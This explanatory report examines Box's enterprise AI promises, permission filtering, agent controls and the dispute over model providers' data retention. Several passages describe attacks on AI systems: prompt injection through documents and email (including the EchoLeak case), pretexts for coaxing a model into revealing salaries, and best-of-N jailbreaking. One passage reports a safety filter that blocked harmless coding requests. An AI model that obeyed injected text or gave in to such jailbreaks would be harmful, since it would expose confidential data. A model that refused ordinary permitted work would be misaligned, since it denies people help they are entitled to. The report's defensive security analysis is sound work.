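# Aaron Levie on enterprise AI trust, data security and model choice

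## Aaron Levie, Box and the promises Box makes about customer data

Aaron Levie is co-founder, chief executive and chairman of Box, a Californian company that stores and manages documents for other organisations. He launched it in 2005 with Dylan Smith, who became its chief financial officer. Customers use Box to keep contracts, financial records, marketing material, research data and product plans. Levie said in an early 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Aaron Levie, CEO of Box, on Box AI, Enterprise Enthusiasm*, that Box had about 115,000 customers and stored well over 100 billion files. Its customers include the investment bank Morgan Stanley and the US Air Force.

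Wheatley (2026), in *Momentum in agentic AI powers Box to a comfortable earnings and revenue*, reported on 1 December 2026 that Box's third-quarter revenue was $333 million, 11% more than a year before. Levie told him that enterprise AI had driven all of the growth. Levie was referring to Box AI, a set of features that answer questions about stored files, summarise them and extract data from them, using other companies' models. He therefore has a large commercial interest in persuading companies that they can safely let AI read their documents.

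### Why companies hesitated

Levie told The Cognitive Revolution that the companies he dealt with in the first years of cloud storage were sceptical and slow. They had to move files out of data centres they ran themselves, trust vendors they had never worked with, and replace physical control of the hardware with programming interfaces, dashboards and audit reports. He found companies much more receptive to AI. Two or three years in, they were looking for more uses than they could practically deploy, though he still listed privacy and security among the obstacles, along with accuracy, cost and the fact that people already do the work.

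Levie had been more specific in September 2023, when a listener to CXOTalk's *Practical Advice on Enterprise AI from CEO of Box* (2023) asked what companies were timid about. He named security, privacy, copyright and litigation. The week before, he had hosted a dinner for about 15 chief information officers. All were trying out AI, but very few had deployed a language model across the whole company.

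This is a seller's impression of his own customers, and no survey backs it. But the worry about documents is easy to understand. A company that uses cloud storage keeps its files with one vendor. If it adds AI, that vendor sends text from those files to a second company, which makes its products by training models on text.

### Training and storing

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using data, and traces of that data can persist in the model. Box's *Enterprise-grade AI security* gives an example of how confidential information could end up there. Someone evaluating a confidential acquisition uses AI to analyze the target's accounts and salaries, likes the answer and clicks the thumbs-up. The AI vendor logs the exchange as helpful and adds it, including the salaries, to the training data for future models. A model trained on a figure once will not necessarily repeat it, but the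 figure is hard to remove from the model.

Data retention means that a model provider stores prompts and answers after it finishes a request, whether or not it trains on them. Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither after the request ends.

A provider could keep every prompt for a month without breaking a promise not to train on them. During that month, an intruder or a curious employee could get access to the prompts, or a court could order the provider to hand them over. Stored prompts could also be used for training later, by mistake or after a change of policy, so Box advises companies to look for vendors that let them switch logging off.

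An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data, with little supervision. Levie uses the word more loosely, and in Box even a chat about one document counts as talking to an agent. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can download, run and modify it. A company can run such a model on its own machines without having to send its documents to a model provider.

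### The path of one question

Suppose a lawyer opens a 20-page contract in Box and asks when it renews. In a support article, Box describes what happens next:

1. Box checks that the lawyer may open the contract before it loads, and checks again, when she asks her question, that she may use Box AI on it.
2. Box cuts the contract into short passages, or chunks.
3. It sends the chunks and the question, encrypted, to an outside provider. There an embedding model turns each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Box saves these lists, the embeddings, in an index of its own.
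4. Box scores each chunk against the question by cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *c* the score is (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|), which approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point the same way. Box picks out the most relevant chunks.
5. It sends those chunks, with the question, to a large language model running in a cloud such as Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud.
6. The model returns an answer with citations, and Box shows both to the lawyer, usually within a minute.

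So the text leaves Box twice. In its FAQ, Box describes sending only the relevant parts of a file to a model, but according to the longer account, it first sends the whole contract to create the embeddings.

Box says that model providers retain no data, in addition to its no-training promise. By its account, a provider processes the query in memory, writes nothing to disk or logs, and deletes the query and result as soon as it has responded. Box says it disables the providers' logging functions to prevent logging. Zero retention may not apply to every model because, according to *AI models*, Box's current catalogue, some models that customers enable themselves can carry additional terms and involve other companies in processing the data.

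Box is less clear about what it keeps itself. According to the FAQ, Box "never stores user queries". It records that a user asked something about a file, but not the question or the answer, and it deletes the exchange when the user closes the document. According to the support article, however, Box keeps no readable text of questions and answers unless the user configures it to. The embeddings stay in the index in any case, and although nobody can read them as text, they are derived from the contract. In the current user guide, Box explains how to reopen past prompts and responses from a session history, resume them, or delete them permanently. Because this history lasts until somebody deletes it, Box does store queries. The FAQ most likely describes an earlier version of the product, but a customer who relied on it would be wrong about the current one.

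### The eight principles

Box collects its promises in the Box AI Principles. Box (2025) put the current version into effect on 4 November 2025. They concern the AI that Box provides to customers, and Levie's own 2025 principles for how Box uses AI internally are a different list. In short form, Box commits to the following:

1. **Choice and control.** Customers configure AI, decide whether it may work on their content and, "in some cases", choose the model.
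2. **No training without approval.** Box will not train AI models on customer content unless the customer explicitly authorises it.
3. **Explanations.** Box tells users, "wherever reasonable", how its AI works and why it gave an answer.
4. **Permissions.** AI obeys the same access rules as everything else in Box.
5. **Data security.** Box protects data with encryption and other standard practices.
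6. **Transparency.** Box is open about its AI practices, technology, vendors and use of data.
7. **Protection of user and company data.** Box complies with the privacy and security rules that apply to it.
8. **Trustworthy models.** Box uses high-quality models from "trusted vendors".

Most of this is what any business software company would promise. The second principle addresses the fear in the thumbs-up story, but it has an exception that Levie left out when he spoke to CXOTalk. He promised there that "no customer data is ever used to train any model whatsoever". He added that there was no logging "that improves the model", which, read strictly, rules out only logs used for training.

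Box's example of the exception is a customer that wants a customised model based on some of its own content. That is a reasonable request, which an absolute ban would rule out. But the second principle doesn't specify who within the customer can authorise the training, or whether the customer can withdraw consent afterwards, which would be hard to honour once the model has been trained on the data. If the content includes a contract, the other party to it has no say. Box also tells buyers that it is crucial to know who owns and controls a model after training, but the principle doesn't settle that either.

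The promise is also about what Box itself does. As for the companies that build and host the models, Box states in its FAQ that they do not train on anything they receive from it. Contracts support that statement. Box's *AI you can trust* says that Box reviews each potential AI partner's security and compliance, then formalises its requirements in contractual terms. The customer is not a party to those contracts, so if a provider broke one, Box would have to find out and enforce it.

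### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Box dates its AI principles to May 2023. The acceptable use policy that Box (2023) introduced on 2 May 2023 refers to the principles without listing them, and deals mainly with what customers must and must not do. Box (2024) posted a version with the full list on its community forum on 22 July 2024. The wording of six of the eight principles, including the ban on training, has not changed since then, and the only change to the sixth principle is an added reference to a web page.

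The first principle did change. In 2024 Box promised "full customer control" and said customers could "enable or disable" AI. The 2025 version drops the word "full", replaces "enable or disable" with "configure", and adds a reference to choosing models "in some cases". Box probably dropped "enable" because customers had less left to enable. From the same day, 4 November 2025, Box AI was on by default for new customers on five plans, from Business Starter to Enterprise Plus, and those who didn't want it had to turn it off. In the use policy issued that day, Box (2025) also changed "When you choose to enable Box AI" to "When utilizing Box AI".

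Customers on those plans can still keep AI away from their files, but they now have to take action to do so. Box also changed the default setting for AI in its official integrations with other software, which was off in an older edition of the administrators' guide and is on in the current one.

Box also loosened part of its use policy. In 2023 it told customers not to use Box AI "to make employment decisions", with similar bans for health, finance, law and education. In 2025 it narrowed these bans to "automated consequential" decisions. The newer wording arguably doesn't cover a recruiter who reads an AI ranking of candidates and then decides for herself. But Box also made customers responsible for configuring, instructing and testing any agents they customise.

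### How much the promises bind

The 2025 principles come with a statement, absent from the 2024 posting, that "this list may evolve". Box does not promise there to notify customers before changing the list. It also does not define "trusted vendor", which leaves Box to decide which vendors qualify.

A customer would do better to look at its contract. In its standard terms, effective 17 August 2026, Box (2026) promises not to train Box AI on a customer's queries or outputs without explicit consent. The terms class queries and outputs as confidential information but "not Content", the word Box uses for stored files. They have no equivalent sentence about training on those files, but a general clause lets Box use content only as necessary to provide its services, or as the terms, the law or an emergency allow. I think that is decent protection, but it is less explicit than the second principle.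 The same terms also replace any other "oral or written statements" about the use of the service, so a customer on standard terms might struggle to enforce the principles, or something Levie said in an interview, as a contract.

 Larger organisations usually negotiate, and where one has a separate paid contract, that contract governs instead.

Box's standard terms also cap its total liability, in most cases at one and a half times the customer's latest monthly or yearly fee or $100, whichever is greater. That would cover very little of the loss for a small firm whose acquisition plans leaked.

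Box also leaves much of the responsibility to the customer. Under the use policy, the customer has "sole responsibility" for using Box AI lawfully and must have people review its output before relying on it for important decisions. Public bodies seem to accept this. The State of Georgia's *Box.com Guidance for Use*, for example, requires agencies to set up their own role-based access, multi-factor authentication and retention policies, and tells them not to allow training on internal data without explicit authorisation.

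Box also says that its AI governance "aligns with" the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This is Box's own judgement, and it names no outside assessor. The "map" function involves working out the context and risks of a system, but Box's entry for it is the use policy, which mostly sets out the duties of customers.

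### What an outsider can check

Anyone can compare the dated versions of the principles, read the list of models and look up Box's government security authorisations, though the authorisations cover security in general and don't show whether anyone trains on the data. A customer's administrators can also see whether Box AI is on and for whom, and its staff can follow an answer's citations back to the source text or test with two accounts whether the AI respects permissions.

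The promises about training and deletion are much harder to test. Customers can't inspect a provider's systems to confirm that it has deleted a document, or see what data goes into the next model. A company could plant an invented phrase in a file and later ask new models about it. If one of them produced the phrase, that would be strong evidence of a leak. If none did, that would prove almost nothing, because models retain little of what appears only once in their training data. For these two promises, customers depend on contracts, any audit reports Box agrees to share, and the damage that a broken promise would do to Box's business.

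## Limiting AI to what each user is allowed to see

Companies need to keep personnel records and layoff plans from most employees as well as from outsiders. A promise not to train AI on these files doesn't stop employees from seeing them. If an AI system can read everything a company stores and will answer anyone who asks, every employee in effect has access to everything. Box's solution is permissions-aware AI, which can draw only on files that the person or agent it acts for is allowed to open.

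### Filtering before the model reads anything

The lawyer in the earlier example asked about one contract that she already had open, so Box only had to check one file. When a question could draw on thousands of files, the filter works like this:

1. A user signs in and asks a question, and the system attaches her identity to the request.
2. The system looks for relevant passages and keeps only those from files she may open. It can search only her files from the start, or search a wider index and throw out the passages she may not see. Box recommends the wider search to developers who build their own index of Box files.
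3. It sends only the remaining passages to the model with her question, and the model answers from them as it did for the lawyer.

Box says its AI excludes from its answers any file the user can't open. Administrators can add further limits. According to Box's *Secure RAG*, a company could stop contractors from asking the AI questions but still let them see what the AI has written in a Hub, a curated collection of documents.

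Levie told TechCrunch in 2025 that limiting AI to what each user is allowed to see is deterministic. A permission check gives the same result every time for the same user, file and settings, while a language model can respond differently to two wordings of the same request, or even to the same wording twice.

Suppose Dana runs payroll and Owen manages a sales team. Both can open the staff handbook, but only Dana can open the salary file. Each asks the AI what the company's designers earn. Dana's search finds passages in both documents, and she gets the figures with a citation to the salary file. Owen's search finds only the handbook, so he learns how the company sets pay and when pay reviews happen, but gets no salaries.

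The company could instead give the model both documents every time and tell it to reveal salaries only to payroll staff. The model would then have the figures when Owen asked, and they would stay secret only if it followed that instruction however he phrased the question. He might say he was covering for Dana, or ask only for the average. A well-trained model would probably refuse most of these requests, but Owen can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. With the filter, no wording will get him the real figures, because the model never receives them. It could still make up a salary, but it would have no salary file to cite.

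The filter can also make answers incomplete. If Owen asks what a project cost but can't open the file on staff costs, he may get a total that looks complete but is too low. Levie described a similar problem in *Every Agent Needs a Box*, a 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He said a banker can often see only a tiny part of the data relevant to the job, perhaps because a colleague never added him to the folder for a deal. An agent with the banker's access has the same gaps. Giving people access to more files would reduce these gaps, but the filter would then hold back less.

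### When an agent works for a group

Limiting access is harder when a group shares an AI agent than when one person asks a question and reads the answer. Levie discussed this problem in a June 2026 post about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working as a shared coworker in the chat service Slack. He argued that the agent needs its own identity and access, because an agent that borrows one person's access can leak whatever that person is allowed to see to the rest of the group.

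Say Dana adds an agent to a Slack channel that she shares with Owen and six others, and connects it to Box with her own account. Owen asks it what the designers earn. The agent searches Box as Dana, finds the salary file and posts the figures in the channel. Box has checked permissions correctly, because Dana may open that file, but eight people read the answer. Making the agent search with the access of whoever asks would stop Owen, but the other seven would still see the reply if Dana asked the same question in the channel.

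Now suppose the agent has its own Box account, and the company invites that account to the handbook and the design team's project folder but not to the salary file. The agent can't post salaries from that file, whoever asks. Dana has to look them up privately, which is a small inconvenience. If *A* is the set of files the agent can open and *M*₁ to *M*₈ are the sets that the eight members can open, the agent can't reveal a file to someone who lacks access to it as long as

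*A* ⊆ *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ … ∩ *M*₈.

A separate identity doesn't guarantee this, because someone could still invite the agent to the wrong folder, and the overlap shrinks when a new person joins the channel. But with a separate identity, somebody has to decide what the agent can open, and its access doesn't grow whenever Dana's does.

Box's *Give an AI agent secure, permission-aware access to enterprise documents* explains that an outside agent acts by default as the user who signs in. Box recommends this for assistants that work on that person's own files. For automated jobs, developers can create a service account, which belongs to software, and invite it to specific folders. Box warns them not to use one "as a hidden superuser". In either case, Box checks permissions on every request. A separate list of allowed actions can further restrict the agent, but it can't give the agent access to files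 that the account couldn't open.

Levie doesn't think an ordinary employee account would be enough for an agent. He told Latent Space that he can't look into a colleague's Box account and isn't liable for what the colleague does there. But whoever creates an agent will probably carry much of the liability for it, so they need to see what it is doing. This oversight can leak data. If Owen gives Dana's agent a confidential file about one of his staff, Dana may see the contents when she reviews the agent's work, although she has no right to open the file. Levie called these "brand new problems" and said companies have so far been in "easy mode", where "the agent just is you". He did not claim that Box had solved them.

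### What Box has announced and what it has released

Levie also argued in June 2026 that agents will use software 100 times more than people do, so they need guardrails, logging and auditing. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. If one file access in 100,000 exposes something it shouldn't, a company whose staff open 10,000 files a day would have one leak every ten days. With 100 times the activity, it would have ten a day. People also tend to notice when they have opened something odd, and an agent might not.

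On 21 July 2026 Box announced a set of such controls for agents built in Box and outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Box adds security controls to govern AI agents working with enterprise content* (2026) reported that the controls would reach customers on the Enterprise Advanced plan "in the coming months". Box also cited its own survey, in which 90% of IT leaders named security, regulation and trust as their biggest reason for hesitating to give agents access to company content. That figure deserves some caution because Box sells these controls.

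Box's documentation describes some of these controls in a narrower form than the announcement. Agent guardrails restrict what custom agents, which customers build in Box, can do. In July Box spoke of requiring approval for deletions and disabling external sharing. The guardrails in its release notice cover three actions: uploading a file, uploading a new version of a file, and creating a note. Administrators can limit each action to files with certain classification labels, or forbid it wherever outsiders have access. The default settings administrators choose apply only to new agents, and whoever builds an agent can change them, so a strict default doesn't guarantee that every agent follows it.

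The access rules based on document classification look more useful. Box could already stop outside software from downloading files with a given label, but an agent that can preview a document can copy its contents without downloading it. Box has now added a setting, off by default, that blocks outside software from previewing, searching or reading the text of labelled files, with exceptions for products the customer approves. If Dana's company labels the salary file "Confidential" and turns this on, an unapproved outside assistant can't read the file even when Dana is signed in.

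Prompt injection is text hidden in a document or message that an AI system mistakes for an instruction. The July announcement described screening every input before it reaches a model, with the option to log, alert on or block a suspected attack. Box's *AI security detection events*, last updated on 29 July, lists only one response, recording the detection and letting the request go ahead. The scans cover Box Agents, but not older agents or those in Box's Shield Pro security product. The guide mentions scanning retrieved content, but the only scanned source it describes is the user's own input. So it isn't clear that Box would catch an instruction hidden in a file, where an attack on a company's documents is more likely.

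Administrators already have a simpler control for outside agents, which usually connect through Box's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. Administrators can switch off groups of tools on that server or make them read-only, and Box hides disabled tools from the agent. In July, Box promised finer rules, such as letting an agent create files only in approved folders. It also promised alerts when an outside agent's activity passes a threshold, audit records of each session, and a setting that holds high-impact actions until a person approves them. It said only that these would arrive in the coming months.

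Box announced more products and features at its BoxWorks conference on 5 November 2026, many of them due later. Box Context Retrieval, built with NVIDIA, finds the passages that best match a question, so that an agent doesn't have to read whole files. Box says on its website that the product checks live permissions at each query, but EconoTimes' *Box Expands NVIDIA Collaboration, Unveils AI Workflow Tool* (2026) reported that Enterprise Advanced customers should expect it in early 2027. Box Architect, which is meant to design and build a workflow from a plain-language goal, was due for a beta test in the last quarter of 2026. In the headline of its announcement, Box (2026) also promised advanced threat detection.

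### Where the filter stops helping

The filter enforces the permissions a company has set, including the bad ones. Box uses what Levie calls a waterfall model, in which access to a folder gives access to everything inside it. Suppose that three years ago someone in payroll saved a copy of the salary file deep inside a folder that the whole company can open. Nobody noticed, because nobody browses there. When Owen asks his question now, the search finds the copy, the filter allows it because he has permission to open it, and the model gives him the figures.

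AI makes existing mistakes like that one much easier to find. Levie says companies store files and then largely forget them, and that agents make the forgotten files valuable again. Labels can help, and Box can apply them automatically, but a rule based on labels misses mislabeled files. A company would be wise to look for widely shared folders before it turns AI on.

Prompt injection is harder to deal with, because it can work even when every permission is right. Dana is allowed to open both the salary file and job applications, which strangers write. If an application contains hidden instructions, her assistant could read it and the salary file in the same task and act on those instructions. The filter doesn't prevent this, since Dana has access to both documents.

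In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot could later pass on information it had permission to read, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Levie expects worse, and told Latent Space that there would be "spectacularly crazy security incidents" in which attackers use prompt injection to extract data.

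Box says in *Overcoming your MCP file, security, and access challenges* that a complete guarantee against prompt injection is impossible because language models are non-deterministic. It adds that the models can't tell data from instructions, which is why an agent may obey hidden text. Box borrows security researcher Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read sensitive data, takes in untrusted text and can communicate with the outside. It says its own MCP server has all three by design.

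Removing any one of them would block this kind of theft, and the third is usually the easiest to remove. An assistant that can only read files and answer Dana has no obvious way to send salaries to a stranger, but it gains one if it can also share files. Box goes further and treats every action that changes something as a possible leak. Even renaming a folder counts, since the new name could carry information to anyone who can see it. Read-only access is therefore a sensible starting point, though it rules out much of what makes agents useful. The Box Agent, which Box made generally available in April 2026, generates new content as well as searching existing content.

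Even a read-only connection lets data out of Box. When Dana uses another company's agent, the passages it retrieves go into that company's system. If she later loses access to the salary file, Box can refuse new requests for it but can't take back the text it has already sent. Box also tells developers that it doesn't enforce permissions when a company copies its files into a separate search index, so they must check each user's current access at every query and update the index when files or sharing settings change.

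Controls inside Box are still useful, because Box has a record of who may open each file, and an outside security product would have to copy that information or request it from Box. But if an agent reads the salary file in Box and then sends an email through another service, Box can detect only that an authorised person's agent read a file, and the email service can detect only that a message went out, so somebody has to connect the two events. Making the agent read-only in Box wouldn't stop the email. Box says the risk grows when an agent connects to several MCP servers, because none of them can detect what the others allow.

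So companies need controls within each application and across all of them. *Securing AI agents*, Box's interview with its security chief, Heather Ceylan, calls for "both deterministic and behavioral guardrails". Deterministic guardrails include permission checks, and behavioral ones include watching for unusual sequences of actions. Levie told Latent Space that agents will need a layer to manage their data access and their work across several systems. He expects identity-management companies to provide part of it, and Box to be involved because so much of what agents need is in files.

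## Choosing among competing models, and the dispute over data retention

Box checks permissions before any text reaches a model, so the checks work the same way whichever model writes the answer. This makes it easier for Box to be model-neutral, meaning that it runs models from several competing developers.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Box built its first generative AI tools using only OpenAI's models. Sutner reports in *Box content management generative AI route is model-agnostic* that Levie had known OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for many years. As other developers released strong models, Box added some from Google, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon. Its chief technology officer, Ben Kus, said Box was "not at all dedicated to any one model".

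### Why Box didn't build its own model

In an interview covered by AIM Research's *Aaron Levie Is Betting on Agents, Not Models*, Levie called the contest between model developers a war "you want to ride the tailwinds of, not play in". Box also rejected fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular job. Levie said the company debated it for about ten minutes and concluded that models were changing too fast for it to be worthwhile.

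Cost was a large part of this. In December 2025 Levie said that developers were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into equipment and research, and that everyone else could use the results immediately. By comparison, Box's revenue is a little over $300 million a quarter. He also said in Axios' *The AI race is "anybody's game," Box CEO Aaron Levie says* that the race to build the best model over the next five years was "anybody's game". If he is right, a company that commits to one developer will probably spend some of those years using the second- or third-best model.

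Levie gave investors another reason for model neutrality on Box's second-quarter earnings call in August 2026. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. He argued that customers become more sensitive to price as their tasks use more tokens, and will therefore want to run those tasks on "platforms that are model neutral", according to Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options*. He pointed to recent price cuts by OpenAI and Google.

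Anthropic also cut a price a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept the base price of its new Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, but charged 75% less for text the model had already processed. Companies that used only Anthropic's models got the discount too, so customers can gain from competition without using several models, as long as the developer thinks they might leave.

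### What customers can choose from

Box divides its catalogue into core models, which it has integrated into Box AI, and customer-enabled models, which customers must request or switch on. The version dated 16 November 2026 listed 43 core language models and ten customer-enabled ones. All ten were betas, which Box provides "as-is".

Box also places each model in a Standard, Premium or Ultra tier based on capability. The tiers roughly follow cost as well, with most of the small, cheap models in Standard. The tier doesn't determine whether a model is core. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's three Fable models are all Ultra, but Astra is core and the Fable models are customer-enabled.

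The choice is narrower for public bodies. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, and its High level covers the most sensitive unclassified data. Box lists these authorisations model by model:

| Developer | Core language models | Highest FedRAMP level listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | None |
| Anthropic | 12 | Moderate |
| Google | 10 | High |
| Mistral | 2 | None |
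| xAI | 2 | None |
| Meta | 1 | None |
| NVIDIA | 1 | None |

An agency that needs FedRAMP High can use only Google's core language models on Box. If Moderate is enough, it can also use Anthropic's, but not those from OpenAI, Box's first partner. These listings apply to the models as Box offers them, and a developer may hold other authorisations for its own products.

Developers who build on Box can switch models by changing one name in their requests. They sometimes have to switch because Box retires models.

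### How Box tests a new model

Box tests models with its Complex Work Eval, a private set of tasks based on office work. An AI agent finds the relevant documents, reads spreadsheets, PDFs, slides and images, and produces something like a report or a financial projection. Box marks the result against a list of weighted criteria, each of which the model passes or fails. In the usual form of such scoring, if criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *p*ᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

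Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Suppose getting a report's total right has a weight of 3 and three minor points have a weight of 1 each. A model that gets only the total wrong scores 50%.

In June 2026 Box compared Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, running both in identical agents and repeating each task. Box's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sets a new bar for enterprise content intelligence* gives overall scores of 83% for Fable and 79% for Opus. Fable's lead was 17 points in media and entertainment but only one or two in law and energy. One task asked for profit forecasts from a spreadsheet in which the revenue figures already included a 20% Argentine tax deduction. Fable correctly accounted for this, while Opus applied the deduction again in four separate calculations.

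Box also found that Fable gave much the same answer each time, while Opus's answers varied more. Consistency matters to a company running a task thousands of times. But outsiders can't rerun Box's private test, and Box reports no margin of error for the four-point difference.

Customers also cannot use Box's scores to rank all the models it offers. Opus 4.8 scored 83% on financial services in June. Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of Box's blog posts, reports that the much newer Opus 5.5 scored only 75% in the same industry, while Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's mid-range line, scored 81% six days later. Box most likely changed the tasks or the marking between posts. Its figures are useful for comparing two models in the same post, but a customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would still have to test both on its own documents.

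### Claude Fable and the 30-day rule

Fable 5 was one of the most capable AI models available when Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. Anthropic stored the model's prompts and answers for 30 days, both on its own service and on other companies' clouds. This policy overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned businesses that they couldn't opt out.

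Anthropic's case rests on attacks that are invisible in any single request. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. Suppose each version has a one-in-1,000 chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

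1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it can't link that request to the other 499 from the same campaign. A simple count of refusals would catch a clumsy attacker, but not one who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Anthropic also said it had found criminals using login details stolen from its business customers, so it couldn't assume that a respectable company's account was safe.

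Customers argue that a provider can't leak or hand over data it doesn't have. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, a court made the company keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes that episode and adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and decides for itself what to flag.

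By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers could open flagged ones only through a logged process, and Anthropic promised not to train on them. These limits may not be enough for a bank or a law firm, because the law can restrict who sees a document. A company that lets another party hold sensitive data may also have to notify its customers and change its contracts. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models because of the retention requirement.

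Box released Fable 5, hosted by Amazon, to its customers on 1 July, according to Box's *AWS Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic says that data retained through Amazon's Bedrock service stays in Amazon's cloud, so customers' prompts may never have reached Anthropic's servers. But the prompts would still have been stored, which conflicts with Box's general statement that model providers retain nothing.

On the August call, Levie said that launching without zero retention had slowed Fable's adoption because customers had to go through a separate exception process. He said Box's generally available models had to meet criteria for zero retention, compliance, hosting and region. He guessed that Anthropic would change course "because they'll see it in the revenue".

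### Anthropic changes course

OpenAI moved first. In August it reaffirmed zero retention for approved businesses using its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse across many requests. Software would scan data stored either on the customer's servers or, in encrypted form, on OpenAI's. OpenAI says its staff don't have the encryption keys. The software would report the type of activity to OpenAI, but not the content.

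On 1 September Anthropic announced something similar. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention.

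This answers much of the privacy argument, but software that checks for misuse still has to read the text, wherever it is. The logs also still exist, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained whether a court could obtain them in a lawsuit against the AI company.

This arrangement also has safety drawbacks. Warning the customer works well if a thief has stolen its password, but badly if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic also argued that it needed to connect activity across accounts, which could be harder if each company holds its own records. It keeps some protection because its real-time filters still apply to all traffic and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer. Its willingness to offer zero retention in the meantime suggests it thought it could tolerate weaker monitoring of selected customers for a few months.

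In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and the new 5.2, so Willing's headline went too far in saying Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement. Anthropic was phasing in the new safeguards, and eligible customers could temporarily use zero retention for their own internal applications. Companies that sell products built on Claude, such as Box, could offer zero retention to their customers only for "certain products" and under terms agreed with Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor Box has said whether Box AI is one of those products.

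### How good was Levie's forecast?

Levie's prediction fits the new safeguards well. In a fuller version of his remarks, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, he expected AI companies to meet their safety needs with something that "technically resembles ZDR", or zero data retention.

Levie's prediction covered only a short period, however. Anthropic made its announcement about a week after the call and had developed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work must have begun before he spoke. His explanation is harder to confirm than his prediction. In an August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company might lose business if competitors didn't impose one too.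 Commercial pressure therefore probably played a part. But Anthropic credits customer feedback, which it could have acted on before losing much revenue, and there are no public figures for the sales lost because of the rule.

Besides data retention, Fable's high price and interrupted start could have slowed its adoption. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that the version Anthropic re-released scored about 10 points lower on a software engineering test, because a new safety filter blocked more harmless coding requests. Results on professional-services tasks, which are closer to what Box's customers do, hardly changed.

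On 16 November Box still listed all three Fable models as customer-enabled betas. This fits Levie's criteria but doesn't prove that retention was the reason. The same group included models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, though Levie had said that most leading developers offered zero retention. Missing certifications may explain the listing of Fable 5.2, which had none, but not that of Fable 5, which had the same certifications as Opus 5.5, a core model.

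The opt-in listing protects customers from a risk Forrester had warned about, that a software supplier could switch on Fable overnight for clients who had never assessed it. Box required customers to opt in even though it had called Fable 5 the biggest improvement it had measured, which is decent evidence that Levie's criteria affect what Box does.

### The case for one supplier

A company that picks one developer has less to test. In the Argentine tax example, two models from the same developer gave different forecasts from the same spreadsheet, so any switch between models can change the numbers in a report. Careful customers would repeat their checks after each switch. Using one developer also means fewer companies handling confidential text, fewer contracts to review, and fewer retention policies that can change with a new release.

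Staff can also build more closely around one developer's features, as Box does for generating documents. According to a case study published by Anthropic, Box's agent typically uses Claude Sonnet to interpret the request and find source files, then often passes the writing to the more capable Claude Opus. Box limits the extra work by sending all model requests through one gateway, which handles access control and logging. But a feature designed around how two Claude models divide the work would probably need redesigning to work as well with Gemini.

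The disadvantage of relying on one supplier became clear in June. A company that used only Anthropic's models and couldn't accept 30-day data retention had to stay on an older Claude model, while one with several suppliers could also try the newest models from OpenAI or Google. The older model might have been adequate for a small firm with modest needs.

Businesses are divided over whether to use several AI models. Box's *Change* (2026), part of a survey report, found that 44% of respondents said using several models was the best way to expand AI, 23% said they standardised on one, and 32% said it depended on the task. In answer to another question, 68% said they were at least somewhat worried about being locked in to one model or provider. The subject is central to Box's sales, but fewer than half of respondents to its survey chose the answer that suits it. Box also says the use of multiple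 models has accelerated, from 2.3 model providers per respondent in 2025 to 3.3 AI tools in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a company could use three tools that all run on OpenAI's models.

### What Box gains from neutrality

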